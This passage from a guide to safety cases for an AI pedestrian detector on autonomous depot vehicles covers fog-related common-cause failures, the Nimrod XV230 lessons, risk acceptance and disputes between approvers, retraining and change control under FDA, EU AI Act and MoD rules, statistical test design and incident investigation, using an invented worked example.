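Some shared causes of failure are physical, such as a power supply that feeds two devices. Engineers can look for these with a zonal hazard analysis, in which they examine everything in one area of a machine at a time, whichever system it belongs to. AAPWG, a working group on ageing military aircraft, advises that if an aircraft has been modified or has been in service for some time, the whole aircraft will probably need this analysis. On the depot vehicle, the engineers would start at the front, where one knock can displace both the camera and the scanner.

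Inspecting the vehicle would not reveal fog as a condition to consider. Suppose the owners had not listed fog separately in the contract and had set both miss rates as averages over all weather. The contract allows the detector to miss 1% of people on open routes and the scanner 0.1%. In this invented example, the devices' misses are independent within each kind of weather, and the devices perform as follows.

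| Weather | Share of encounters | Detector misses | Scanner misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 98% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 0.0002% |
| Fog | 2% | 20% | 3% | 0.6% |
| All weather | 100% | 0.89% | 0.099% | 0.0122% |

Both devices meet their limits on average. A reviewer who multiplies the two averages, at 0.1 encounters an hour, gets 0.88 failures to stop per million hours, just inside the target of 1. But the correct calculation multiplies the miss rates within each kind of weather before averaging:

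$$0.98 \times 0.005 \times 0.0004 + 0.02 \times 0.20 \times 0.03 \approx 0.000122$$

Both devices therefore miss the same person in about 1.2 of every 10,000 encounters, or 12 failures per million hours. The depot's fleet would fail to stop about once every two years instead of once every 25. Only 2% of encounters happen in fog, but they account for about 60% of the people the scanner misses, and the detector is also worst at finding people in fog. In fog, the rate is 600 failures per million hours.

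Even this may be too low, because fog varies. Suppose half of it is thin and half is thick. If the detector misses 5% of people in thin fog and 35% in thick, and the scanner misses 1% and 5%, their averages in fog are still 20% and 3%, but the failure rate rises from 12 to 18 per million hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider multiplying failure rates in this way simplistic. They accept that systems with diverse safeguards are generally more reliable, but say it is not feasible to confirm that the safeguards fail independently. Some situations are hard to interpret, and every device may fail in them together. However, engineers can gain modest confidence that failures are independent, and can find signs that they are not.

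Without any assumption about independence, the depot could rely only on the better device. The scanner alone, at 1 miss in 1,000, would allow up to 100 failures per million hours. To meet the target alone, it would have to miss no more than 1 person in 100,000. The depot therefore has to count both devices in its argument and search thoroughly for conditions that would make both fail at once.

#### The clause that should have caught it

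The contract's independence assumption is that the detector misses at most 1 in 100 of the people whom the scanner misses. In this example, it misses about 1 in 8. The safety engineer is responsible for that assumption and should have tested it before anyone signed.

The test has to take place in conditions where both devices are likely to perform poorly. In 500 staged encounters in fog, there is a 95% chance that both devices miss the same person at least once. If the 500 encounters had the depot's usual mix of weather, the chance would be 6%. Proving the whole-vehicle target directly would take about 300,000 encounters without a double miss, or roughly four years at 200 a day.

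When fog is a separate condition, as in the depot's amended contract, the detector fails immediately because it misses 20% of people in fog and the limit is 1%. But the contract lists fog only because somebody thought of it, and the independence assumption also covers steam, dust and anything else that nobody listed. The scanner's limit is still an average, so the owners should set a separate limit for each weather condition there too.

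#### Keeping the vehicles out of the fog

If the vehicles never run in fog, the failure rate falls to 0.2 per million hours. Burton and McDermid explain that under ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, engineers respond to a condition that exposes a known weakness by either changing the design or restricting the system's use. They add that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for undiscovered conditions.

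The restriction works only if people enforce it. To stay within the target, the depot can let through no more than about 1 in 15 of the foggy encounters that the restriction is meant to prevent. The safety engineer owns the contract's entry on operating conditions but is not at the depot on autumn mornings. The restriction must therefore belong to the duty holder, who decides when the vehicles run and must make sure someone enforces it on every shift.

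"Do not operate in fog" is too vague to enforce. The shift manager could instead park the fleet whenever a painted post 40 metres away is hard to see, if tests have shown that both devices work at that visibility. Fog can drift in after the morning check, so a visibility sensor that parks the vehicles automatically would be safer. The remote supervisor can also stop vehicles, but is too busy with alerts to be the main safeguard.

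### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft was divided among organisations, and its failure is well documented, although it involved no AI. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave QC led an independent review, which the government published in 2009 as *The Nimrod Review*.

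Fuel had reached a very hot air pipe in a bay beside one of the tanks. Manufacturers had created the danger in stages. They fitted the original pipe in about 1969, added to it in about 1979 and installed a permanent system for refuelling in flight in about 1989. The most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during refuelling. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is "at least as likely as not" that nothing on the aircraft failed technically. The pipe was meant to be hot, and the valve that released the fuel worked as designed.

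The safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, was the best opportunity to notice this. A training company has reprinted the review's executive summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. It describes how three organisations shared the work:

| Organisation | Role | Main failings |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Carried out the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose the scale of this at handover |
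| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Managed the work and carried out the third phase | Did not read the reports carefully, signed off the manufacturer's work, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable" |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Signed off the work without reading any of the manufacturer's reports |

The fatal hazard, H73, was among those left both open and unclassified, so anyone who had looked it up would have found the work unfinished. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

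Reading the reports would not have been enough, because parts of them were false. The Military Aviation Authority gives several examples. The safety case relied on fire detection and suppression in a zone that had neither. It described the hot pipe as in use only while the engines started, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight. Its estimate for fuel-coupling leaks was one per million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational fleet had about one leak a fortnight. Aircrew and maintainers could have corrected these errors, but Haddon-Cave found that staff at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the case and that very few knew it existed.

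Haddon-Cave recommended a single, concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, backed by one register of risks. He meant the new name to stop authors from assuming that the aircraft was safe, as everyone had assumed of the Nimrod because it had flown for 30 years. His recommendation supports a single system argument, but it is weaker evidence against dividing that argument into modules. BAE Systems could have hidden its open hazards just as easily in an undivided document, and the project team could have left that document unread too. However, dividing the work among three organisations made it easier for each to assume that another had checked.

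### One person accepts the total risk

For military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority requires the owner of the safety case to declare that the aircraft is safe to operate, that people are operating it safely, and that the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The authority warns that treating equipment risks separately makes this overall judgement hard to follow. Some design hazards are controlled by operators' procedures, and some human errors depend on the design. In the authority's experience, people often miss these connections. The depot's fog restriction is one such connection, because it is a procedure that makes up for a weakness in two sensors.

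Commercial aviation has no single owner for the whole safety argument. The manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each argue for the safety of their own area. The Military Aviation Authority believes this works because airlines operate in a clearly defined, stable and well-understood setting. The depot is small and orderly, but it retrains its detector four times a year and has no comparable history, so it needs one person to add up the risks.

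Adding up the risks can change priorities. With operation in fog barred, the fleet would fail to stop on open routes about 0.008 times a year. Near blind corners, if the detector only just meets its limit, a vehicle would arrive at full speed in front of someone about 0.1 times a year. More than 90% of this combined risk is at the corners, so the duty holder should next spend money on barriers or mirrors there. Neither the lead data scientist nor the AI officer would have reason to make that comparison. The duty holder still has to add brake failures and collisions with forklifts before accepting the total.

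The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group sets out what to present to the person deciding whether to accept a risk when the justification depends on benefits. Whoever writes the argument describes the risk and the controls, explains why reducing the risk further is impracticable, describes the benefits, and argues that they justify the remaining risk. The argument should include evidence against that conclusion. The writer also states how the organisation will monitor the risk and what would prompt it to act.

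A manager who wanted to run the vehicles in fog would find this difficult to write. Driving time would increase by roughly 2%, but the failure rate on open routes would be about 60 times higher. Further risk reduction is clearly practicable, since staff can move urgent supplies with hand trolleys on foggy mornings.

Running the system requires both the AI officer's consent and the duty holder's acceptance. The officer can refuse the detector because of how the supplier collected its images or which people it fails to detect. By consenting, the officer confirms that there is no such objection, but does not accept the risk of a collision or oblige the duty holder to run the system.

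### When one approver says yes and the other says no

If the AI officer consents and the duty holder refuses, the vehicles stay parked. This would be the right result if the detector module were acceptable but the integration argument failed because of fog. The duty holder could then approve the vehicles for clear weather only.

Suppose instead that the duty holder is satisfied, but the AI officer refuses the detector because the test included only 12 encounters with wheelchair users. The vehicles are not approved to run without the detector, so in practice the refusal takes the fleet out of service. In clear air, the scanner alone would allow 40 failures per million hours on open routes, and near blind corners it cannot prevent a collision. To run without the detector, the depot would need a new system argument, with fences that cut encounters on open routes to a fortieth of their current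 number and much lower speeds at the corners.

A refusal with such consequences will bring pressure on the AI officer, so the depot should agree on a route for disputes before it has one. For example:

1. The vehicles stay parked, or keep to whatever use both people still approve.
2. Each person writes down which claim they dispute and what evidence or restriction would change their mind.
3. They have five working days to agree, with help from the duty holder's reviewer.
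4. If they cannot agree, the depot's chief executive decides and records the reasons.

Many disputes should end at the second step. The AI officer might accept 299 successful encounters with wheelchair users, or a rule that keeps the vehicles off routes that wheelchair users take. The duty holder can arrange either without admitting that the original test was inadequate.

The dispute over how long to keep images of staff would probably go to the chief executive. More testing would not settle it, because the safety engineer and the AI officer disagree about how much safety matters relative to privacy. The chief executive might let investigators keep the images of missed people until each investigation ends and have the supplier delete the others after a month, if a lawyer confirms that this is allowed.

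The chief executive's power to overrule a refusal needs limits. Nobody can overrule a test result or waive a legal requirement. A chief executive who overrules a refusal should sign in place of the person who refused and answer for the decision. If the duty holder had to sign instead, the signature would become a formality and the wrong person would be answerable after an accident. The depot's board should see every decision that overrules a refusal, because the chief executive may be under pressure to keep deliveries moving. Haddon-Cave found that financial targets had displaced airworthiness as a priority in the Ministry of Defence in the years before the Nimrod loss.

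A UK defence project would have to fit its process for accepting the system to the approval levels in JSP 936, under which the most serious AI risks already go to senior officials or ministers. Even if a senior official approved the AI, the duty holder would still have to decide whether to accept the safety risk.

### A reviewer's checklist

Writing a safety case and challenging one take different skills, and Haddon-Cave, drawing on an article by Kelly, warns that the ability to challenge is too often missing. The reviewer should therefore be someone who did not write any of the modules, and should have time to do the following before the duty holder signs:

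1. **Recalculate the joint failure rate in each condition.** Multiplying two averages is a warning sign.
2. **List what the safeguards share.** Include power, mountings, brakes, computers, weather and the people who maintain them.
3. **Attend a timed test of the whole vehicle.** Ask for the slowest result and check how busy the computer was.
4. **Count the open and unclassified hazards.** Read the entry for each one that could kill somebody, and do not rely on a summary that calls the work complete.
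5. **Go and look at the protections.** If the argument relies on a visibility sensor, find it and cover it to see whether the vehicles stop.
6. **Ask operators and maintainers what is wrong.** Show them how the argument describes their work, and compare its failure rates with the repair records.
7. **Ask each signatory what they read.** Someone who has seen only the slides should not sign yet.
8. **Trace every restriction to a person on shift.** That person should know how to recognise the condition, and someone should cover for them when they are away.
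9. **Read the acceptance statement.** It should give the total remaining risk, the restrictions on use and the name of the person who accepts it, and should mention any refusal that someone overruled.

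## Keeping the arguments valid after changes and incidents

The duty holder's signature covers the vehicles, routes and working practices that the owners examined before signing, and these soon change. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants an assurance case to keep up with changes in a system's design, use and context, and with what people learn from running it. This is harder with several owners, because each hears about different changes. The lead data scientist knows that the detector has new weights, and the depot's managers know that they have ordered two more vehicles. If they don't tell each other, their arguments become inconsistent.

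| Change | What the owners reopen | Who must know | Can the vehicles keep running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the detector | The detector module, and the system argument if a guarantee or condition changes | AI officer, safety engineer, duty holder | Yes, with the old version until the new one passes |
| A new camera or route | Both modules and the integration argument | Every owner | Yes, with the old camera and routes until the owners re-sign the contract |
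| More vehicles per supervisor | The system argument and the detector's limit near blind corners | Every owner and the supervisor | Yes, with the present fleet |
| A new AI officer | The approval of the detector module, but not its evidence | Every owner and the supervisor | Yes, if somebody still has the power to suspend the detector |

The vehicles can keep running in these cases only if the owners hear about the change beforehand. A new camera voids the contract, so the fleet has to stop if a mechanic fits one before reporting it.

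Some changes are easy to overlook because each side assumes the other is responsible for them. If the manufacturer installs a faster computer, the supplier may see no change to the detector, and the manufacturer may see no reason to test it again. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to show that performance is still satisfactory after a substantive change to the system that hosts the AI, such as a new processor or operating system (paragraph 176). Teams must also repeat the ethical risk assessment when a material change suggests a different overall risk (paragraph 86), and the new assessment may move the decision to a higher level of approval.

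Buying vehicles looks like a staffing question. Going from ten vehicles to twelve triples the supervisor's average wait, but it also affects the detector. If ten vehicles meet someone stepping out at a blind corner 20 times a year, twelve will do so 24 times. To stay within the duty holder's tolerance of 0.1 unslowed arrivals a year, the detector could then miss at most

$$\frac{0.1}{24} = \frac{1}{240}$$

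of these people. The supplier's 598 test encounters in each condition support a limit of 1 in 200. A limit of 1 in 240 needs 718. The depot's contract has no clause about fleet size, so the purchase would not trigger a review. The duty holder should add one.

### Handing over to a new officer

A new AI officer inherits approvals that someone else gave. When AI moves between organisations, for example from development to operational use, the Ministry of Defence requires the outgoing Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that the receiving organisation has proper accountability mechanisms. The incoming officer must understand and accept the risk (paragraph 102). The depot can follow the same two steps when its AI officer changes, although the paragraph covers only transfers of AI.

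The departing officer hands over the detector module, the unresolved doubts about it, the restrictions on use and the record of past refusals. The new officer reads them and either renews the approval or writes down what would have to change. If the officer leaves without notice, a named deputy takes over the power to suspend the detector, and no new version is released until someone can approve it. The duty holder also needs a deputy. The vehicles should stay parked if nobody has the authority to accept their risk.

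### One index of valid versions

To avoid reissuing every module when one changes, the depot follows the suggestion of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group and lists the valid versions in a single index, similar to the Master Record Index used in aerospace. An away goal can still name the module it points to, without a version number. Here is how the depot's index might change after a retraining:

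| Item | Index 12 | Index 13 |
|---|---|---|
| System argument | 4 | 4 |
| Detector module | 7 | 8 |
| Vehicle module | 3 | 3 |
| Module on the lawful use of images | 2 | 2 |
| Safety case contract | 5 | 5 |
| Detector software on the vehicles | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The last row is meant to prevent a mismatch between the paperwork and the vehicles. Ordinary software can compare the installed detector with the index and keep the vehicle from starting if they differ.

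An index cannot show that the versions it lists are compatible, so the duty holder should sign a new one only after the owners have confirmed that every guarantee and assumption in the contract still holds. The depot should keep the old indexes, because an investigator will need to know which versions were valid on the day of an accident.

### Noticing changes that nobody planned

Contract clauses work for changes that somebody decides to make. For other changes, the Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor both the operating environment, to check that the system stays within its operational design domain (paragraph 179), and the AI's performance (paragraph 180). How often each needs checking depends on the context. In the depot, fog can arrive in minutes, so a sensor has to monitor for it continuously, but a monthly check of what people are wearing may be enough.

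The scanner can be used to check the detector with little extra work. Whenever the scanner registers an obstacle that the detector has not reported, the vehicle saves the images, and a reviewer determines whether the obstacle was a person. The ten vehicles drive 40,000 hours a year, so at 0.1 encounters an hour they meet about 333 people a month on open routes. A detector at its limit would miss about three of them. The depot could reopen the detector module after any month with eight or more misses. A detector at its limit would reach that threshold by chance in about 2% of months, while one whose miss rate had risen to 3% would reach it in about 78%.

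This check cannot find people whom both devices miss, and they are the most at risk. It is also slow to reveal a problem that occurs in only one condition. If 5% of encounters happen in low sun, the monthly total includes only about 17 low-sun encounters, so the reviewer should keep a running count for each condition.

Counting encounters also tests the encounter rate that the duty holder assumed. If a new shift pattern raises that rate from 0.1 an hour to 0.15, the expected number of failures to stop rises by half, even though both devices work as well as before.

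### Testing a retrained detector

Retraining can make a model worse at tasks it previously did well. For example, if the supplier adds images of people in winter coats, the new detector may recognise the coats but start to miss people in reflective vests. A test with coats alone would not reveal this. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires tests of both new and existing behaviour after an update, including regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether anything has got worse (paragraph 172). Users must also take part in testing after retraining (paragraph 122). A forklift driver in the depot, for example, might be the first to notice that the vehicles now brake more sharply.

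Regression tests show whether the new version is worse than the old one. The contract also requires evidence that it meets the agreed limits. Suppose it misses one person in 299 encounters in low sun on open routes. The supplier may say that it has passed, because 1 in 299 is only about 0.3% and the limit is 1%. But the contract asks for 95% confidence. The upper bound at that confidence is the miss rate *p* at which a detector would have just a 5% chance of doing this well or better:

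$$(1-p)^{299} + 299\,p\,(1-p)^{298} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.0158$$

The detector's true miss rate could be as high as about 1.6%, or 1 in 63, so it fails the contract. The detector may be good enough, but the test has not shown that it is.

#### Why more tests afterwards do not repair the result

The supplier will probably offer to run another 174 encounters, making 473. This second chance would let a detector at the limit pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, as the original test-size calculation showed. If the tester also extends the test to 628 encounters after a second miss and to 773 after a third, the pass rate rises to 10.7%. Each of these totals would give 95% confidence if planned in advance as a single test, but extending the test after each miss gives only about 89%.

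The depot can allow for a miss if it fixes the rule before testing. For example, a detector passes if it misses nobody in 350 encounters. If it misses exactly one person, the tester stages 164 more, and the detector passes if it misses nobody else. A detector at the limit then passes with probability

$$0.99^{350} + \left(350 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{349}\right) \times 0.99^{164} \approx 0.0499$$

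which is within the permitted 5%. One that misses only 1 person in 1,000 passes 91% of the time, compared with 74% for the test of 299. The depot can use this rule for the next version, but not for this one, whose result it already knows.

Allowing some misses matters more when a version must pass several tests than when it must pass only one. Each version faces eight tests, covering four conditions on open routes and the same four near blind corners, with 3,588 encounters in all. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 in every condition would complete all the encounters without a miss only about 3% of the time. A rule that allowed no misses would therefore block most good updates and tempt people to explain misses away.

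Meanwhile, the old version stays on the vehicles. If the supplier retrained the detector because the old version was missing people in winter coats, the duty holder may have to restrict the routes until a new version passes. The supplier can add the images of the missed person to the training data, but the tester then needs new encounters for the next final test.

### Changes approved in advance

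The depot could avoid a new approval for each of its four retrainings a year by agreeing on the permitted changes beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already allows this for medical devices. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without another submission.

The current text is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts. For the depot's detector, these might be:

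- **The planned changes:** retraining on new images of people, from the same camera and on the same routes.
- **The method for making them:** how the supplier collects images, retrains and tests the detector, installs it and tells the supervisor.
- **The likely effects:** better recognition of winter coats, set against the risk of forgetting vests or raising more false alarms.

The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives details that a manufacturer should check against the new edition. FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Without the comparison with the original, a detector could get slightly worse at every retraining and still pass each comparison.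 FDA also asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will prevent their developers from learning too much about the data.

If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change. It can repeat the tests only if the root cause is unrelated to the plan. In the depot, a camera cable that came loose during the test might justify a repeat, but difficulty with low sun would not.

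A significant change probably needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or departs from the plan's method. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) confirms that the 2025 edition also covers when a change still requires a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires FDA's review too.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" (Article 43). Article 3 defines this as a change, made after the system goes on sale or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that its provider defined and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

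Both approaches make changes easier if they are planned in advance. FDA reviews and authorises the plan, whereas under the AI Act it forms part of a conformity assessment that some providers carry out themselves. For unplanned changes, FDA considers whether the change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, while the test under the AI Act is whether the change affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

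Since the 2026 reform, Article 43 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Machinery Regulation instead defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Like Article 43, it excludes changes that the manufacturer planned. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a depot that redesigns its own braking controls could legally become the manufacturer.

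The UK Ministry of Defence requires procedures to keep modified AI acceptably safe and to make sure people understand any change in risk (paragraph 181). The rule that a risk owner needs access to a reused model's known errors also covers retrained models (paragraph 166). The depot could combine the two approaches. The AI officer and the duty holder would approve a retraining plan once a year, and the duty holder would still read the list of known errors before signing each new index.

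### After an incident

Suppose a vehicle comes round a blind corner at full speed and knocks over a cleaner, who is only bruised. The supervisor stops that vehicle. The duty holder and the AI officer can each stop the whole fleet, and either should do so at once, because nobody yet knows whether the other nine vehicles have the same fault.

The shift manager helps the cleaner and keeps everyone else away from the vehicle, because wiping the lens or restarting the computer could destroy evidence. The duty holder's reviewer then photographs the camera and copies the images, scanner readings, brake commands, supervisor's log and the index that was valid that day. The supplier, the supervisor and the shift manager, whose staff check the camera, should not do this alone, since the records may count against them.

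The supplier may have some of the evidence, and it deletes most images of staff after a month. The reviewer should tell the supplier the same day to keep everything from that vehicle, and the AI officer, who set the deletion rule, should confirm the exception.

#### How a finding reaches the other argument

In this example, the images show that the cleaner never entered the camera's view. A rack had knocked the camera a week earlier and turned it by four degrees. The data scientist finds that the detector worked correctly on the images it received. The safety engineer finds that the scanner and brakes worked as designed, since they cannot prevent a collision at a blind corner. Both findings are correct, and if the two governance chains investigated separately, each could close its investigation.

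The depot therefore needs one incident record, which neither chain can close alone. The reviewer links every finding to the contract entries it affects. Here, the assumption that the camera points straight ahead was false, which voids the contract and reopens both modules. The supplier has to test how far the camera can turn before the detector misses too many people. The safety engineer has to find a stronger mount and check whether the same knock moved the scanner. In the system argument, the duty holder has to reconsider the risk at the corners.

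The number of incidents is also evidence. The duty holder accepted about 0.1 unslowed arrivals a year at blind corners. If that figure is right, there is about a 10% chance of at least one in any year, so a single collision does little to disprove it. The chance of two or more is about 0.5%, so two in a year would be a strong reason to doubt the figure. Here, the misaligned camera is enough to reopen the argument after one collision.

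#### Reassigning responsibilities

The safety engineer owned the assumption about the camera, and shift staff checked it by eye. A person glancing at a camera cannot reliably see that it has turned by four degrees, so retraining or disciplining the staff would not fix the problem. The owners should update the responsibility model and give the task to someone who can do it. The safety engineer could add an automatic check against a painted mark at the charging station, and the shift manager could withdraw any vehicle that fails. Both have to agree to their new duties before the vehicles restart.

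Nobody should lead an investigation into their own decision. The duty holder's reviewer can lead this one, but if the question is whether the duty holder should have opened the route at all, the chief executive should appoint someone from outside the depot. The cleaner also needs to know where to complain and seek a remedy. The Ministry of Defence requires clearly signposted ways to seek redress wherever AI may affect people's well-being (paragraph 51).

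The fleet can restart when the owners have re-signed the contract, the AI officer has re-approved the detector, and the duty holder has accepted the remaining risk. If the camera is the only cause, staff can inspect the other nine vehicles and return the sound ones to service first, but only after the owners have replaced the check that failed.
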